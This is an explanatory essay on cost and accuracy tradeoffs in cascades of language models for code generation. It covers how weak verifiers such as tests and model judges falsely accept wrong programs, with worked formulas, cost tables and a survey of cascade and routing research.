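# Weak verifiers and escalation decisions in cascades of language models for code generation

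## How a code cascade works and how wrong code gets through

A cascade of language models tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger, more expensive one only if the first answer fails a check. In code generation, the answer is a program, and the check determines whether that program goes to the user. The check may be a set of tests, a trained scoring model, or another language model that reads the program and gives a verdict. Escalation means handing the task from the cheap model to the strong one.

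An oracle is a check that is always right, so it would send all the wrong programs, and only the wrong programs, to the strong model. Formal mathematics has something close to an oracle, the proof checker, which is a program that confirms each step of a proof. Ordinary software rarely has anything comparable, and most cascades for code rely on a weak verifier, which accepts some wrong programs or rejects some correct ones.

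### One task, two models

Task 30 of HumanEval, OpenAI's benchmark of 164 short Python exercises, asks for a function, `get_positive`, that takes a list and returns only the positive numbers. The prompt, which *CodeCoT* (2023) reprints, also gives two example inputs with their expected outputs. In the first, the list `[-1, 2, -4, 5, 6]` should become `[2, 5, 6]`. The second input has eleven integers, including one zero, and the expected output omits the zero.

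The cascade sends this prompt to the cheap model, which returns a program. The check then runs the program on the two examples. Suppose the cheap model has written `item >= 0` where it needed `item > 0`. The program keeps the zero in the second example, so its output differs from the expected one and the check fails. The cascade then sends the task to the strong model. If the cheap model had written `item > 0`, both outputs would have matched, and the user would have received the cheap model's program without paying for a call to the strong model.

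The strong model's code often does not have to reach a minimum score. In the cascade in *Model Cascading for Code* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the last and largest model returns its best program whatever its score, because there is no further model to call.

The two examples in the prompt are visible tests, which means the system may use them while it works. HumanEval also stores a separate set of tests for each task, and researchers normally run these only after the system has finished, to grade the result. These are hidden tests, and they serve as the benchmark's oracle. Whether a test is visible or hidden depends on how a study uses it. Some researchers give HumanEval's grading tests to the system as its check and then grade the outcome with a larger suite, which makes the original tests visible. A cascade in a company usually has no hidden tests, so its operators have no final grading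 to show which accepted programs were wrong.

### Deciding before or after the answer

Routers and cascades both divide work between cheap and strong models. In their survey of the two methods, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish a router, which makes a single decision from the request before any model has answered, from a cascade, which runs the smaller model first and escalates if the response looks insufficient.

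The cascade therefore has better information than a router. A router would probably classify `get_positive` as easy and send it to the cheap model, and no later step would examine the program. A cascade does examine the program, but it also runs the cheap model on tasks that need the strong one, and on those tasks the user waits for two answers in succession. Many systems combine the methods, using a router to send obviously hard requests straight to the strong model and a cascade for the rest. Moslem and Kelleher describe one such hybrid, by Dekoninck and colleagues, who identified the estimate of answer quality, which the check provides in a cascade, as the critical factor in choosing models well.

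### Where the idea came from

Cascades are older than language models, but according to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), earlier ones sorted inputs into a fixed set of labels. The paper extended the method to paid language models that answer in free text. A small trained model scores each answer's reliability from 0 to 1, and the cascade accepts the answer if its score reaches a threshold. In one task, predicting the direction of the gold price from financial headlines, the cascade accepted an answer from GPT-J, a small model, if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, a second inexpensive model, with a threshold of 0.37, and called GPT-4 only if that answer also fell short. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate. In the best case, the saving reached 98% with no loss of performance.

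*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained scorer with the small model's assessment of its own answer. The small model answers a question about a supplied text and is then prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. The system repeats this check several times, uses the share of "correct" verdicts as a confidence score, and calls the larger model if the score is too low. Because such self-assessment is noisy, *AutoMix* also includes a more elaborate decision rule, which learns from past cases how far to trust the score and can avoid escalating a question that neither model is likely to answer correctly. *AutoMix* cut computing costs by more than half for comparable performance.

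Neither FrugalGPT nor AutoMix dealt with code. FrugalGPT's tasks were headlines, legal sentences and reading comprehension, and AutoMix's were dialogue and questions about a given passage. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues turned to code completion in 2024, they knew of no published cascade for it, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of evaluating the output. In their cascade, each model writes tests along with its programs. It saved 26% on average and 70% at best. These figures are not directly comparable with FrugalGPT's 98%, which was measured against one call to the most expensive model on the market, because Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared their cascade with single models that were already writing several programs and testing them.

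### Why the price gap matters

The most a cascade can save depends on the price gap between its cheaper and more expensive models. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI's 2026 price list, *Flagship models*, puts GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 100 times the price of GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. A later edition adds GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, 80 times the Luna prices above. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same $8 and $40 for the company's most capable generally available model, but recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding.

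For a request with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about two cents and GPT-6 Luna costs less than 0.03 cents. A wasted call to Luna therefore adds little to the total cost. Checking a program can cost more than generating it, especially if the check uses more model calls.

The saving shrinks quickly when the hard tasks are also long. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which the expensive model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one and receives only 2% of requests. If all requests are the same length, the bill falls by a factor of about 17. If the 2% use a hundred times as many tokens as the others, it falls by a factor of only about 1.5. A weak cheap model also reduces the saving, because every failure triggers a full call to the strong model. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*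 (2026) makes this objection and concludes that cascades are poorly suited to strict budgets.

### Two errors of unequal weight

A program is either correct or wrong, and the check either accepts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct program** | The user gets good code at the low price | False rejection: a needless retry or escalation |
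| **Wrong program** | False acceptance: the user gets wrong code | The task goes to the strong model, as intended |

A false rejection wastes money and time, but the task then goes to the strong model, which will usually solve a problem that the cheap model has already solved. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same point about systems that keep generating programs until one passes. If the check rejects a correct program, the system can generate another.

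Strong models sometimes fail where cheaper ones succeed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran three sizes of one model family on HumanEval and found two of the 164 tasks that only the smallest model could solve. In the gold-price task of Chen, Zaharia and Zou, a cheaper model was right and GPT-4 was wrong for about 6% of the headlines. So when a verifier rejects correct code, escalation occasionally replaces it with wrong code, though the loss is small in these cases.

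In a false acceptance, the check passes a wrong program, and the system returns it to the user without calling the strong model and records a success. False rejections add to the escalation count, so an operator may notice that the strong model is getting more work than expected. False acceptances instead lower the bill and raise the share of tasks that the cheap model appears to handle. An operator who watches only cost and pass rate could therefore loosen the check, see both improve, and ship more broken code than before.

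The harm from accepting wrong code depends on what the program is for. A small bug may not matter in a throwaway script, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that in security-sensitive software it can become an exploitable vulnerability. The number of false acceptances a cascade can tolerate can be calculated, and it depends on the cheap model's error rate as well as on the check.

### A wrong program that passes

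HumanEval's task 30 has also produced a false acceptance, which Stroebl and colleagues report in their study of repeated sampling. CodeGen-6B, a small code model that is now several years old, wrote this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The filter is correct, including for the zero in the second example. The fault is in `int(item)`, which cuts the decimals off every number the function keeps. Given `[0.5, -2, 3.7]`, the function should return `[0.5, 3.7]` but returns `[0, 3]`, and 0 is not positive.

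The prompt's two examples and HumanEval's own grading tests for this task contain only integers, which `int` leaves unchanged, so the program passes both sets. It failed only on HumanEval+, an extended suite that includes decimal inputs. A cascade that checked the program against either of the smaller sets would have accepted it and stopped there.

The prompt asks for positive numbers, so a user could pass in a list of prices and get back wrong prices with no error message. One could argue that the program is still correct, because the prompt never mentions decimals and its examples suggest whole numbers. Calling a program "correct" always relies on some standard, which in benchmark studies is the larger test suite. Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program that passes the full extended suite is correct, and they add that if this assumption fails, the problem they describe is worse than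 their figures indicate.

A current cheap model might well avoid this mistake, but any program that fails only on decimals would still pass the tests. Running the tests again does not help, because they use the same integers each time. Such errors can also fall mostly on one group of users. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of all requests but wrong on every request about one kind of drug interaction. It meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality while failing that group of users completely. A test suite without decimals could similarly let through code that fails customers who work with decimals.

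### A warning about "false positive"

Papers on verification generally use "false positive" for a wrong program that passes the check, as Stroebl and colleagues do, because a positive result there means a pass. In work on bug detection, a positive result is an alarm, so a false positive is correct code that the tool has flagged. Anthropic uses the alarm sense when it announces fewer false positives from the biology safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. A reader of both literatures can easily mistake which error a low false positive rate refers to. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion because they describe what the check did.

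The false acceptance rate is the share of the cheap model's wrong programs that pass the check. Stroebl and colleagues also use the term soundness for the probability that the check rejects a wrong program, so the false acceptance rate is one minus soundness. They use completeness for the probability that the check accepts a correct program, so the false rejection rate is one minus completeness.

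### Kinds of check

Tests written by people run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests written by a language model work the same way, but the model supplies the inputs and expected results, which may be wrong. A trained scorer, such as the one in FrugalGPT, learns from answers marked right or wrong and estimates the chance that a new one is right. A language-model judge reads the program and gives an opinion on it. In AutoMix, the judge is the model that wrote the answer. A system can also check whether answers agree, which requires neither tests nor a judge. It collects several answers to one prompt, from different models or from one model asked repeatedly, and escalates when they differ too much.

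A ranker resembles a verifier, but it orders several candidate programs and returns the top one, even if all of them are wrong. It can serve as a check only if its score for a program indicates whether that program is likely to be correct, regardless of the other candidates. A cascade can then set a threshold and escalate when the best candidate scores below it.

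## Calculating when to accept and when to escalate

The same check can improve one cascade and spoil another, because its effect depends on the models on either side of it. Five numbers are enough to estimate that effect for a cascade of two models:

- p is the cheap model's accuracy, the share of tasks for which it writes a correct program.
- b is the share of its correct programs that the check accepts.
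- a is the false acceptance rate, the share of its wrong programs that the check accepts.
- s1 is the strong model's accuracy on the tasks that the cheap model gets right.
- s0 is the strong model's accuracy on the tasks that the cheap model gets wrong.

In the terms of Stroebl and colleagues, b is completeness and 1 − a is soundness.

### The accuracy of a two-model cascade

A correct program can reach the user by three paths. The cheap model may write it and the check accept it, which happens on a share p·b of tasks. The check may reject a correct program, after which the strong model solves the task again, on a share p·(1 − b)·s1. Or the cheap model may write a wrong program, the check reject it and the strong model succeed, on a share (1 − p)·(1 − a)·s0. Together:

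cascade accuracy = p·b + p·(1 − b)·s1 + (1 − p)·(1 − a)·s0

The strong model alone would solve p·s1 + (1 − p)·s0. Subtracting this from the line above leaves two terms:

cascade minus strong model alone = p·b·(1 − s1) − (1 − p)·a·s0

Rejected tasks cancel out of the comparison because they go to the strong model with or without the cascade. On accepted tasks, the cascade gains accuracy when it keeps a correct program for a task the strong model would have failed, and loses accuracy when it keeps a wrong program for a task the strong model would have solved. The cascade is therefore more accurate than the strong model alone when p·b·(1 − s1) is greater than (1 − p)·a·s0.

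With p = 0.6, b = 0.9, s1 = 0.95 and s0 = 0.5, the cheap model gets 600 of 1,000 tasks right. The strong model alone solves 570 of those 600 tasks and 200 of the other 400, or 770 in all.

A check with a = 0.30 between the models accepts 540 of the 600 correct programs and 120 of the 400 wrong ones. The strong model receives the remaining 340 tasks and solves 57 of the 60 that the cheap model had solved and 140 of the 280 that it had not. The cascade solves 540 + 57 + 140 = 737 tasks, 33 fewer than the strong model alone, and 120 of the 660 programs the check accepts are wrong.

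A check with a = 0.05 accepts only 20 wrong programs. The strong model then solves 190 of the 380 tasks whose wrong programs the check rejected, and the total rises to 787. This cascade is more accurate than the strong model alone because it keeps 27 correct programs for tasks the strong model would have got wrong and loses 10 tasks through false acceptance.

### The break-even false acceptance rate

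Setting the gain equal to the loss and solving for a gives the break-even rate:

break-even a = p·b·(1 − s1) / ((1 − p)·s0)

In the example, the threshold is 0.027 / 0.2 = 0.135, so a check that passes more than 13.5% of the cheap model's wrong programs makes the system less accurate than the strong model alone.

The break-even rate is very sensitive to s1. If the strong model solved 99% of the tasks that the cheap model solves, instead of 95%, the rate would fall from 0.135 to 0.027. At 100% it would be zero, and the cascade could match the strong model only if the check never passed a wrong program. A higher s0 also lowers the break-even rate, because each false acceptance is then more likely to lose a task that the strong model would have solved. With s0 at 0.9, the rate is 0.075. A better cheap model raises the rate, to 0.36 if p is 0.8 and nothing else changes. In practice, s0 would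 probably fall as well, because the tasks that a better cheap model fails are harder.

Recent benchmarks show how much s1 and s0 can vary with the tasks. On *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of 642 software engineering tasks, frontier models solve about 99%, and the best system fails only four. If s1 were 0.995 and s0 0.99 on such tasks, with p and b as before, the break-even rate would be about 0.7%. A cascade could save money there but could hardly improve accuracy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), whose tasks experts wrote for codebases unfamiliar to the models, leaves more room for improvement. The scores of the two leading models correlated at only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by 40 points or more on 14 tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. These figures show that a leading model can fail where another succeeds, but they do not give s1 for a cheap and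 a strong model, because both models are strong.

The share of accepted programs that are correct depends on p as well as on the check:

accepted-set accuracy = p·b / (p·b + (1 − p)·a)

If a check passes 90% of correct code (b = 0.9) and 30% of wrong code (a = 0.30), then 82% of the code it accepts is correct when the cheap model is right 60% of the time. That share rises to 96% when the model is right 90% of the time and falls to 56% when it is right 30% of the time. An operator who moves a check from easy tasks to hard ones will therefore ship a larger share of wrong code, even if a stays the same.

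The value of a may also change when the cheap model changes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 language models as verifiers with 15 as generators and found that the verifiers caught fewer of the errors made by stronger generators. Strong generators carried an early mistake through a coherent solution, without the contradictions that helped verifiers spot weak generators' errors. If an upgrade raised p from 0.6 to 0.7 but also raised a from 0.1 to 0.2, the check would accept 60 wrong programs per 1,000 tasks instead of 40. These verifiers were models reading solutions, so the finding may not hold for test suites, but an operator who replaces the cheap model should measure a again.

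### What the formula assumes

The calculation uses one value of s0 for all the tasks that the cheap model gets wrong and one value of s1 for all the tasks it gets right, regardless of the check's verdict. It therefore assumes that the strong model's success is independent of the check's verdict, given whether the cheap model's program is correct.

This fails if the check is really measuring task difficulty. Programs for easy tasks may look cleaner and pass more often, so the accepted tasks will be ones that the strong model would also have found easy. Suppose the strong model would have solved 98% of the tasks where the accepted program is correct and 70% of those where it is wrong, and still solves 770 tasks overall. The break-even rate then drops from 0.135 to about 0.039. The cascade with a = 0.05 solves 767 tasks instead of 787, slightly fewer than the strong model alone.

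The assumption can also fail in the cascade's favour. If a specification leaves an edge case unstated and both the cheap model and the tests miss it, the strong model could easily miss it too, and escalation would not have helped. If the strong model would have solved only 20% of the falsely accepted tasks, the break-even rate rises to about 0.34, and even the check with a = 0.30 leaves the cascade three tasks ahead. The cascade still delivers the same 120 wrong programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to expect shared mistakes, because when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. That result comes from questions with fixed answers and résumé scoring, where agreement on an error is easier to define than for programs.

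Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give an exact formula for the cascade's error rate that needs no such assumption. It starts from the error rate of a system that escalates the same share of tasks at random. It then subtracts the covariance between escalation and the cheap model's errors, which measures how well the check finds wrong programs. Finally, it adds the covariance between escalation and the strong model's errors, which measures how much the escalated tasks tend to be hard for the strong model too. In the example with a = 0.05, random escalation would solve 675 tasks. Finding the cheap model's errors adds 204, and the greater difficulty of the escalated tasks subtracts 92, which again gives 787.

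Zellinger and Thomson consider the strong model's covariance much smaller in practice than the cheap model's, and they judge cascades by the cheap model's covariance alone. In the example, the strong model's covariance is nearly half as large as the cheap model's, so leaving it out would greatly overstate what the check contributes.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested the effect of shared difficulty with simulated confidence scores. Such scores are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Bouchard kept the AUROC at 0.90 for the first model's answers and varied how much of the score came from difficulty common to all the models. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, a score that reflected only the first model's correctness beat random escalation by 5.3 percentage points.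 When the score reflected shared difficulty as far as the simulation allowed, the difference was −0.1 points. Two scores with the same AUROC for the first model's code can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for deciding when to escalate.

The check's two acceptance rates can differ from task to task, and an average hides this. An average a of 0.05 may mean a rate near zero on most tasks and near one on a few. The users who bring those few tasks then receive most of the wrong code, as in the drug-interaction example of Elbakoury and colleagues. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) allows for these differences in a similar formula for systems that generate many answers and check each one.

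### Adding prices and a penalty for wrong code

Let a call to the cheap model cost 1 unit and a call to the strong model 10, and let the check be free for now. Every task uses the cheap model, and the escalated share, p·(1 − b) + (1 − p)·(1 − a), also uses the strong one. To combine cost and errors in a single figure, an operator can add a penalty for each wrong program delivered.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Strong model alone | Cascade, a = 0.30 | Cascade, a = 0.05 |
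|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 770 | 737 | 787 |
| Wrong programs accepted by the check | none | 120 | 20 |
| Calls to the strong model | 1,000 | 340 | 440 |
| Price of model calls | 10,000 | 4,400 | 5,400 |
| Total with a penalty of 20 | 14,600 | 9,660 | 9,660 |
| Total with a penalty of 100 | 33,000 | 30,700 | 26,700 |
| Total with a penalty of 500 | 125,000 | 135,900 | 111,900 |

The stricter check adds 1,000 units of calls to the strong model and yields 50 more correct programs, so it is worth using if a wrong program costs more than 20 units, the price of two strong calls. The cascade with the weaker check has a lower total cost than the strong model alone until the cost of a wrong program reaches about 170 units. If a strong call costs two cents, 170 units is 34 cents, or about 20 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, which is less than most bugs cost in code that people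 rely on.

A cascade saves money over always calling the strong model only if the share of tasks it accepts exceeds the combined price of the cheap call and the check divided by the price of the strong call. With a free check, this threshold is 10%. If the check costs 5 units, the threshold rises to 60%, and the cascade with a = 0.05, which accepts 56% of tasks, costs more than calling the strong model every time.

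False rejections also add to the cost. If b falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while a stays at 0.05, the cost rises from 5,400 to 7,200 units and the number of correct programs falls from 787 to 778, so making a check stricter in this way can worsen both.

Zellinger and Thomson price errors the same way. Their "price of error" is the lowest sum at which an organisation would be indifferent between suffering a mistake and receiving the money. They tested three cascades on the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The strong model was Qwen3 235B, and the check was the cheap model's judgement of its own answer. When waiting time was ignored, using the strong model alone was generally the better choice once an error cost more than $0.10. When each minute of waiting cost 50 cents, that threshold rose to $10, because the strong model was slow and the cascades often avoided using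 it.

One of the three cascades, with Llama 3.1 405B as the cheap model, was an exception. It beat the strong model at error prices up to $10,000, even though Llama 3.1 405B performed poorly on its own. Zellinger and Thomson attribute this to Llama's ability to recognise its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results, but they expect the effect to be small because the grader had the reference answers.

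They nevertheless recommend that practitioners typically use the most powerful model available for meaningful work. This is sound advice when the check is poor, but a high penalty for errors favours the strong model only if the cascade makes more errors than the strong model does. The cascade with a = 0.05 in the table is the better choice at every penalty. The exception they make to their recommendation is consistent with this.

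Systems with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a cascade that checked factual claims against source texts had a balanced accuracy of 74.10%, compared with 73.83% for a frontier model, at about a third of the cost. But its false verification rate was 19.22%, compared with 14.14% for the frontier model. If approving a false claim does more harm than doubting a true one, the two systems are not equally good, and false approvals should carry a larger penalty.

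### The rule for a single task

The totals above describe a batch. The cascade itself has to decide one task at a time, after the cheap model has answered and the check has given its result. Let q be the probability, given that result, that the cheap program is correct, and let r be the probability, given the same information, that the strong model's program would be. Let V be the value of a correct program over a wrong one, which is the penalty in the table seen from the other side, and let C be the strong model's price. Accepting is worth q·V. Escalating is worth r·V − C. The cascade should therefore escalate when

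(r − q)·V > C

that is, when the expected gain in correctness, times its value, exceeds the price of the strong model. The cheap model's price does not appear because the cascade has already spent it.

With V = 100 and C = 10, the strong model has to raise the chance of a correct program by more than 0.10:

| Cheap program correct (q) | Strong program correct (r) | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
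| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Accept |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Escalate |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Do not escalate |

The last row has the lowest score, but it still does not justify calling the strong model, which would probably fail too. A low score means that the cheap model's program is likely to be wrong, but the decision to escalate also depends on whether the strong model is likely to do better, and it may not be on very hard or badly specified tasks. AutoMix used a more elaborate decision rule to try to recognise such cases.

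When a cascade does not escalate, the program may still be unfit to use. The cascade can then return it with a warning, pass the task to a person or give no answer. Zellinger and Thomson include a price for giving no answer, so a system can compare it with the other options.

Tasks that both models fail also limit what any check can achieve. The 1,000-task example has 200 such tasks, so even an oracle could not raise the cascade above 800 solved tasks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this limit for larger groups of models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 17 models failed the same 5.2% of the questions, so no method of choosing among them could score above 94.8%. On a graduate-level science benchmark, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of the 130 questions covered, so no comparable limit applied.

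A pass/fail check produces only two values of q. With a = 0.30, a rejected program has an 18% chance of being correct, against 58% for the strong model's replacement, so escalating is worthwhile if V is above about 25. An accepted program has an 82% chance, against 87% for the strong model's replacement. Once V exceeds 200, the operator should escalate accepted programs too, which means abandoning the cascade. (The batch calculation gave a lower figure, 170, because an operator who abandons the cascade in advance also saves the cost of calling the cheap model.) With a = 0.05, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time and the strong model would be right 93% of the time, so accepting is always better.

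### When the cheap model's score is enough

Most cascades estimate only q and escalate when it falls below a fixed threshold, without using r. The self-testing cascade of Chen, Zhu and colleagues works this way. Theory that predates language models explains when leaving r out is safe.

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. Chow studied pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states that, if declining carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. Here, an answer is wrong with probability 1 − q, a wrong answer loses V, and the penalty for handing over the task is C, so the system should hand it over when (1 − q)·V > C. With V = 100 and C = 10, it should do so when q is below 0.90.

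Chow's rule is the escalation rule with r set to 1, which assumes that whoever receives a rejected task always gets it right. That may be reasonable for a human expert. But if the strong model has only a 70% chance of getting each task right, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and a cascade that kept the threshold at 0.90 would pay for many calls that were not worth their price.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. It reports better results with separate thresholds on satellite and aerial images. A code cascade could use different thresholds for different kinds of task, such as database queries and numerical routines, if its scores are too high for one of them.

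*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) separates two properties that make a score useful, calibration and sharpness. If a score is calibrated, 80% of the programs scored 0.8 are correct. A sharp score is often close to 0 or 1. A check that gave every program 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated for a cheap model with p = 0.6 but useless for choosing which programs to escalate. The paper studies when a cheap check should call a better check, such as a human inspector, rather than a better model. For a calibrated score, the best policy uses two thresholds, accepting high scores, rejecting low ones and using the better check for those in between. The escalation rule can also have two thresholds if most tasks with very low scores are too hard for both models.

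Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when a cascade can ignore r. Their optimal rule for two classifiers is the one derived above, in which the second model takes over if its probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost. A threshold on the first model's confidence does equally well if that confidence ranks the inputs in the same order as the first model's advantage over the second. This holds, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every input. The two orders differ in the last two rows of the table above, where the task with the lower score has much less to gain from escalation.

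They demonstrated three ways for it to fail, using image classifiers:

- The second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained one mainly on pictures of dogs. A confidence threshold sent it other hard pictures too, on which it was worse than the first model.
- The labels are noisy. When they assigned random labels to some classes, neither model could do better than chance on those images, but low confidence still sent them to the second model.
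- The data shift. When they trained on many images of some classes and few of others, then tested on a balanced set, the larger model coped better with the rare classes, and a confidence threshold took no account of this.

Each has a plausible counterpart in code. A strong model may perform poorly in an obscure programming language, a vague specification may leave both models guessing at what the hidden tests check, and a company's tasks may differ from those it used to tune the threshold.

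The paper's remedy is a small extra model that sees only the first model's output and learns to predict how much the second would improve on it. This helped in all three settings, though the extra model sometimes overfitted its training data. Bouchard later tried the same target with language models. On LiveCodeBench, a score trained to predict the benefit of escalation from the text of the prompt and answer made a cascade 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. A score trained on the same text to predict only the first model's correctness gave 4.7 points. But an untrained score computed from the first model's token probabilities gave 7.1 points, so in this case predicting the benefit of escalation added little over a good simple score.

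Bouchard also varied the number of models. Two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points across five benchmarks. Allowing a third model added at most 0.43 points on average, and it did not help on LiveCodeBench with any of the nine scores tested. This suggests that operators should work on improving the score before adding more models.

### Routing and cascading under one rule

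Routing and cascading involve the same choice at different times. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2025) derives both from one principle, which is to choose the model with the highest estimated quality on the task minus λ times its estimated cost. λ converts money into quality, and the operator sets it so that average spending meets the budget. With λ = 1/V, this principle becomes the escalation rule above.

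A cascade applies the principle again after every answer. It compares stopping now with running the next model, the next two, and so on, because the next model may be poor at the task and the one after it good. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a cheap model gives a long answer that is only 30% likely to be right. They then lower the strong model's estimated quality to 0.6 and raise its estimated cost to 2. If λ is 0.1, the expected gain in quality of 0.3 exceeds the weighted cost of 0.2, so the cascade continues. If λ is 1, the weighted cost is 2, so the cascade stops with an answer that is probably wrong. Their hybrid, cascade routing, can also skip models or run them in any order.

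A plain threshold is optimal in this framework only under restrictive conditions, mainly that the estimated quality and cost of the remaining models do not vary from task to task. Jitkrittum and colleagues had found a similar result for classifiers.

The gains depend on the accuracy of the quality estimates. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from eleven models, by adding random noise to the true quality of each answer. They scored each method by its average quality across a range of budgets. With five models, a threshold cascade scored 82.3% under little noise and 69.4% under heavy noise, barely above the 69.2% from mixing the models in fixed proportions regardless of the task. Noise in the estimates made before generation lowered routers' scores most, while noise in those made afterwards lowered cascades' scores most. Random noise understates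 the problem with weak checks, though, since a real check can miss the same kind of error every time.

Two experiments involved code. One combined LiveCodeBench with algebra problems and used small Qwen models specialised in either coding or mathematics. The estimator's input included which benchmark each question came from, which was nearly all the information required for routing, and routing scored 58.2%. Generation gave the estimator little more information than whether the models' answers agreed. The threshold cascade scored 47.0%, compared with 45.2% for mixing the models in fixed proportions, and the improved cascade scored 48.7%.

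The other used SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, with ten systems from its 2024 leaderboard and running time as the cost. Here cascading did far better than routing:

| SWE-Bench, ten systems | Average quality across budgets |
|---|---|
| Fixed mixture of systems | 40.5% |
| Routing | 40.5% |
| Threshold cascade | 38.5% |
| Improved cascade | 53.2% |
| Cascade routing | 54.2% |

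In this experiment, the quality estimates after generation were the benchmark's ground-truth results for whether each patch passed the hidden tests, so a was 0 and b was 1. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it by arguing that writing a test to reproduce a bug is often easier than fixing the bug. That may be true, but a test that reproduces the reported bug may not catch a patch that breaks something else.

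The figures therefore show how well a cascade can spend its budget with an oracle. Even so, the threshold cascade scored low. The oracle gave only pass or fail, so the threshold could either accept every patch or accept only correct ones. In the second case, q was known exactly, but the cascade ignored r and kept paying for further systems on issues that none of them could fix.

The 54% does not show what a cascade with ordinary tests would achieve, because false acceptances were impossible in the setup that produced it. With ordinary tests, they would accumulate over a long cascade. If a check wrongly passed 5% of bad patches, independently for each system, an issue that none of the ten systems could fix would still end in an accepted patch about 40% of the time.

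## Checking code with tests written by people

The break-even rate is useful only if the operator knows roughly how often the check accepts wrong programs. For tests written by people, researchers have estimated this by rejudging programs that had passed, using a stricter standard.

### What a pass leaves open

A program that passes a set of tests has produced the expected results on the chosen inputs, on the machine where the tests ran. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, calls such a program "plausible" and uses "correct" only for one that behaves as intended on all the inputs it should handle.

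The most familiar reason that faulty code passes its tests is that nobody tested the inputs on which it fails, such as the decimals in HumanEval's task 30. Coverage tools, which report the lines that the tests executed, do not solve this problem. The two examples in task 30 execute every line of the faulty function without exposing the fault.

A program can also be correct but too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) calls such programs "slow positives". Stroebl and colleagues found a solution to HumanEval's task 15 that passed the original tests but ran out of time on larger inputs. Their time limit was one second or four times the running time of the reference solution, whichever was longer.

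When a problem leaves requirements unstated, tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code. In HumanEval's task 149, some programs raise an error on an empty list, but the extended tests expect them to return an empty list. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) examined 122 programming contest problems and found 35 with correct solutions that failed the tests. Some of those tests required one particular output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem had ruled out.

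Security is harder to test this way, because ordinary tests describe ordinary use and an attacker will choose other inputs. A program can pass them all without validating its input or handling errors. Some checks need no expected output, though. Wu and colleagues describe a tool, Opad, that looks only for crashes and memory errors, and it rejected 321 of 427 patches that had passed their tests but were known to be wrong. (A patch is a change to existing code.)

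A test can be wrongly recorded as passed. Wu and colleagues describe an early study of automatic repair in which the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, and the repaired interpreter was part of the system that checked its own test results.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Stroebl and colleagues asked whether a weak model that keeps writing programs until one passes can match a single answer from a strong model. They checked the programs with the original tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. They then used two larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge the programs that passed. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. After they removed tasks with faulty or contradictory tests, 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP tasks remained.

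Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that failed the larger suite. The relationship was close to linear and held across model families, and it limits how much retrying can help. Suppose that 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and that a strong model's single answer is correct 85% of the time. Even if the weak model retries until every task has a passing program, only 80% of those programs will be correct. Several of the models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o answer, however many times they retried.

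Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on the 70 HumanEval tasks and 128 MBPP tasks where fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the tests were correct.

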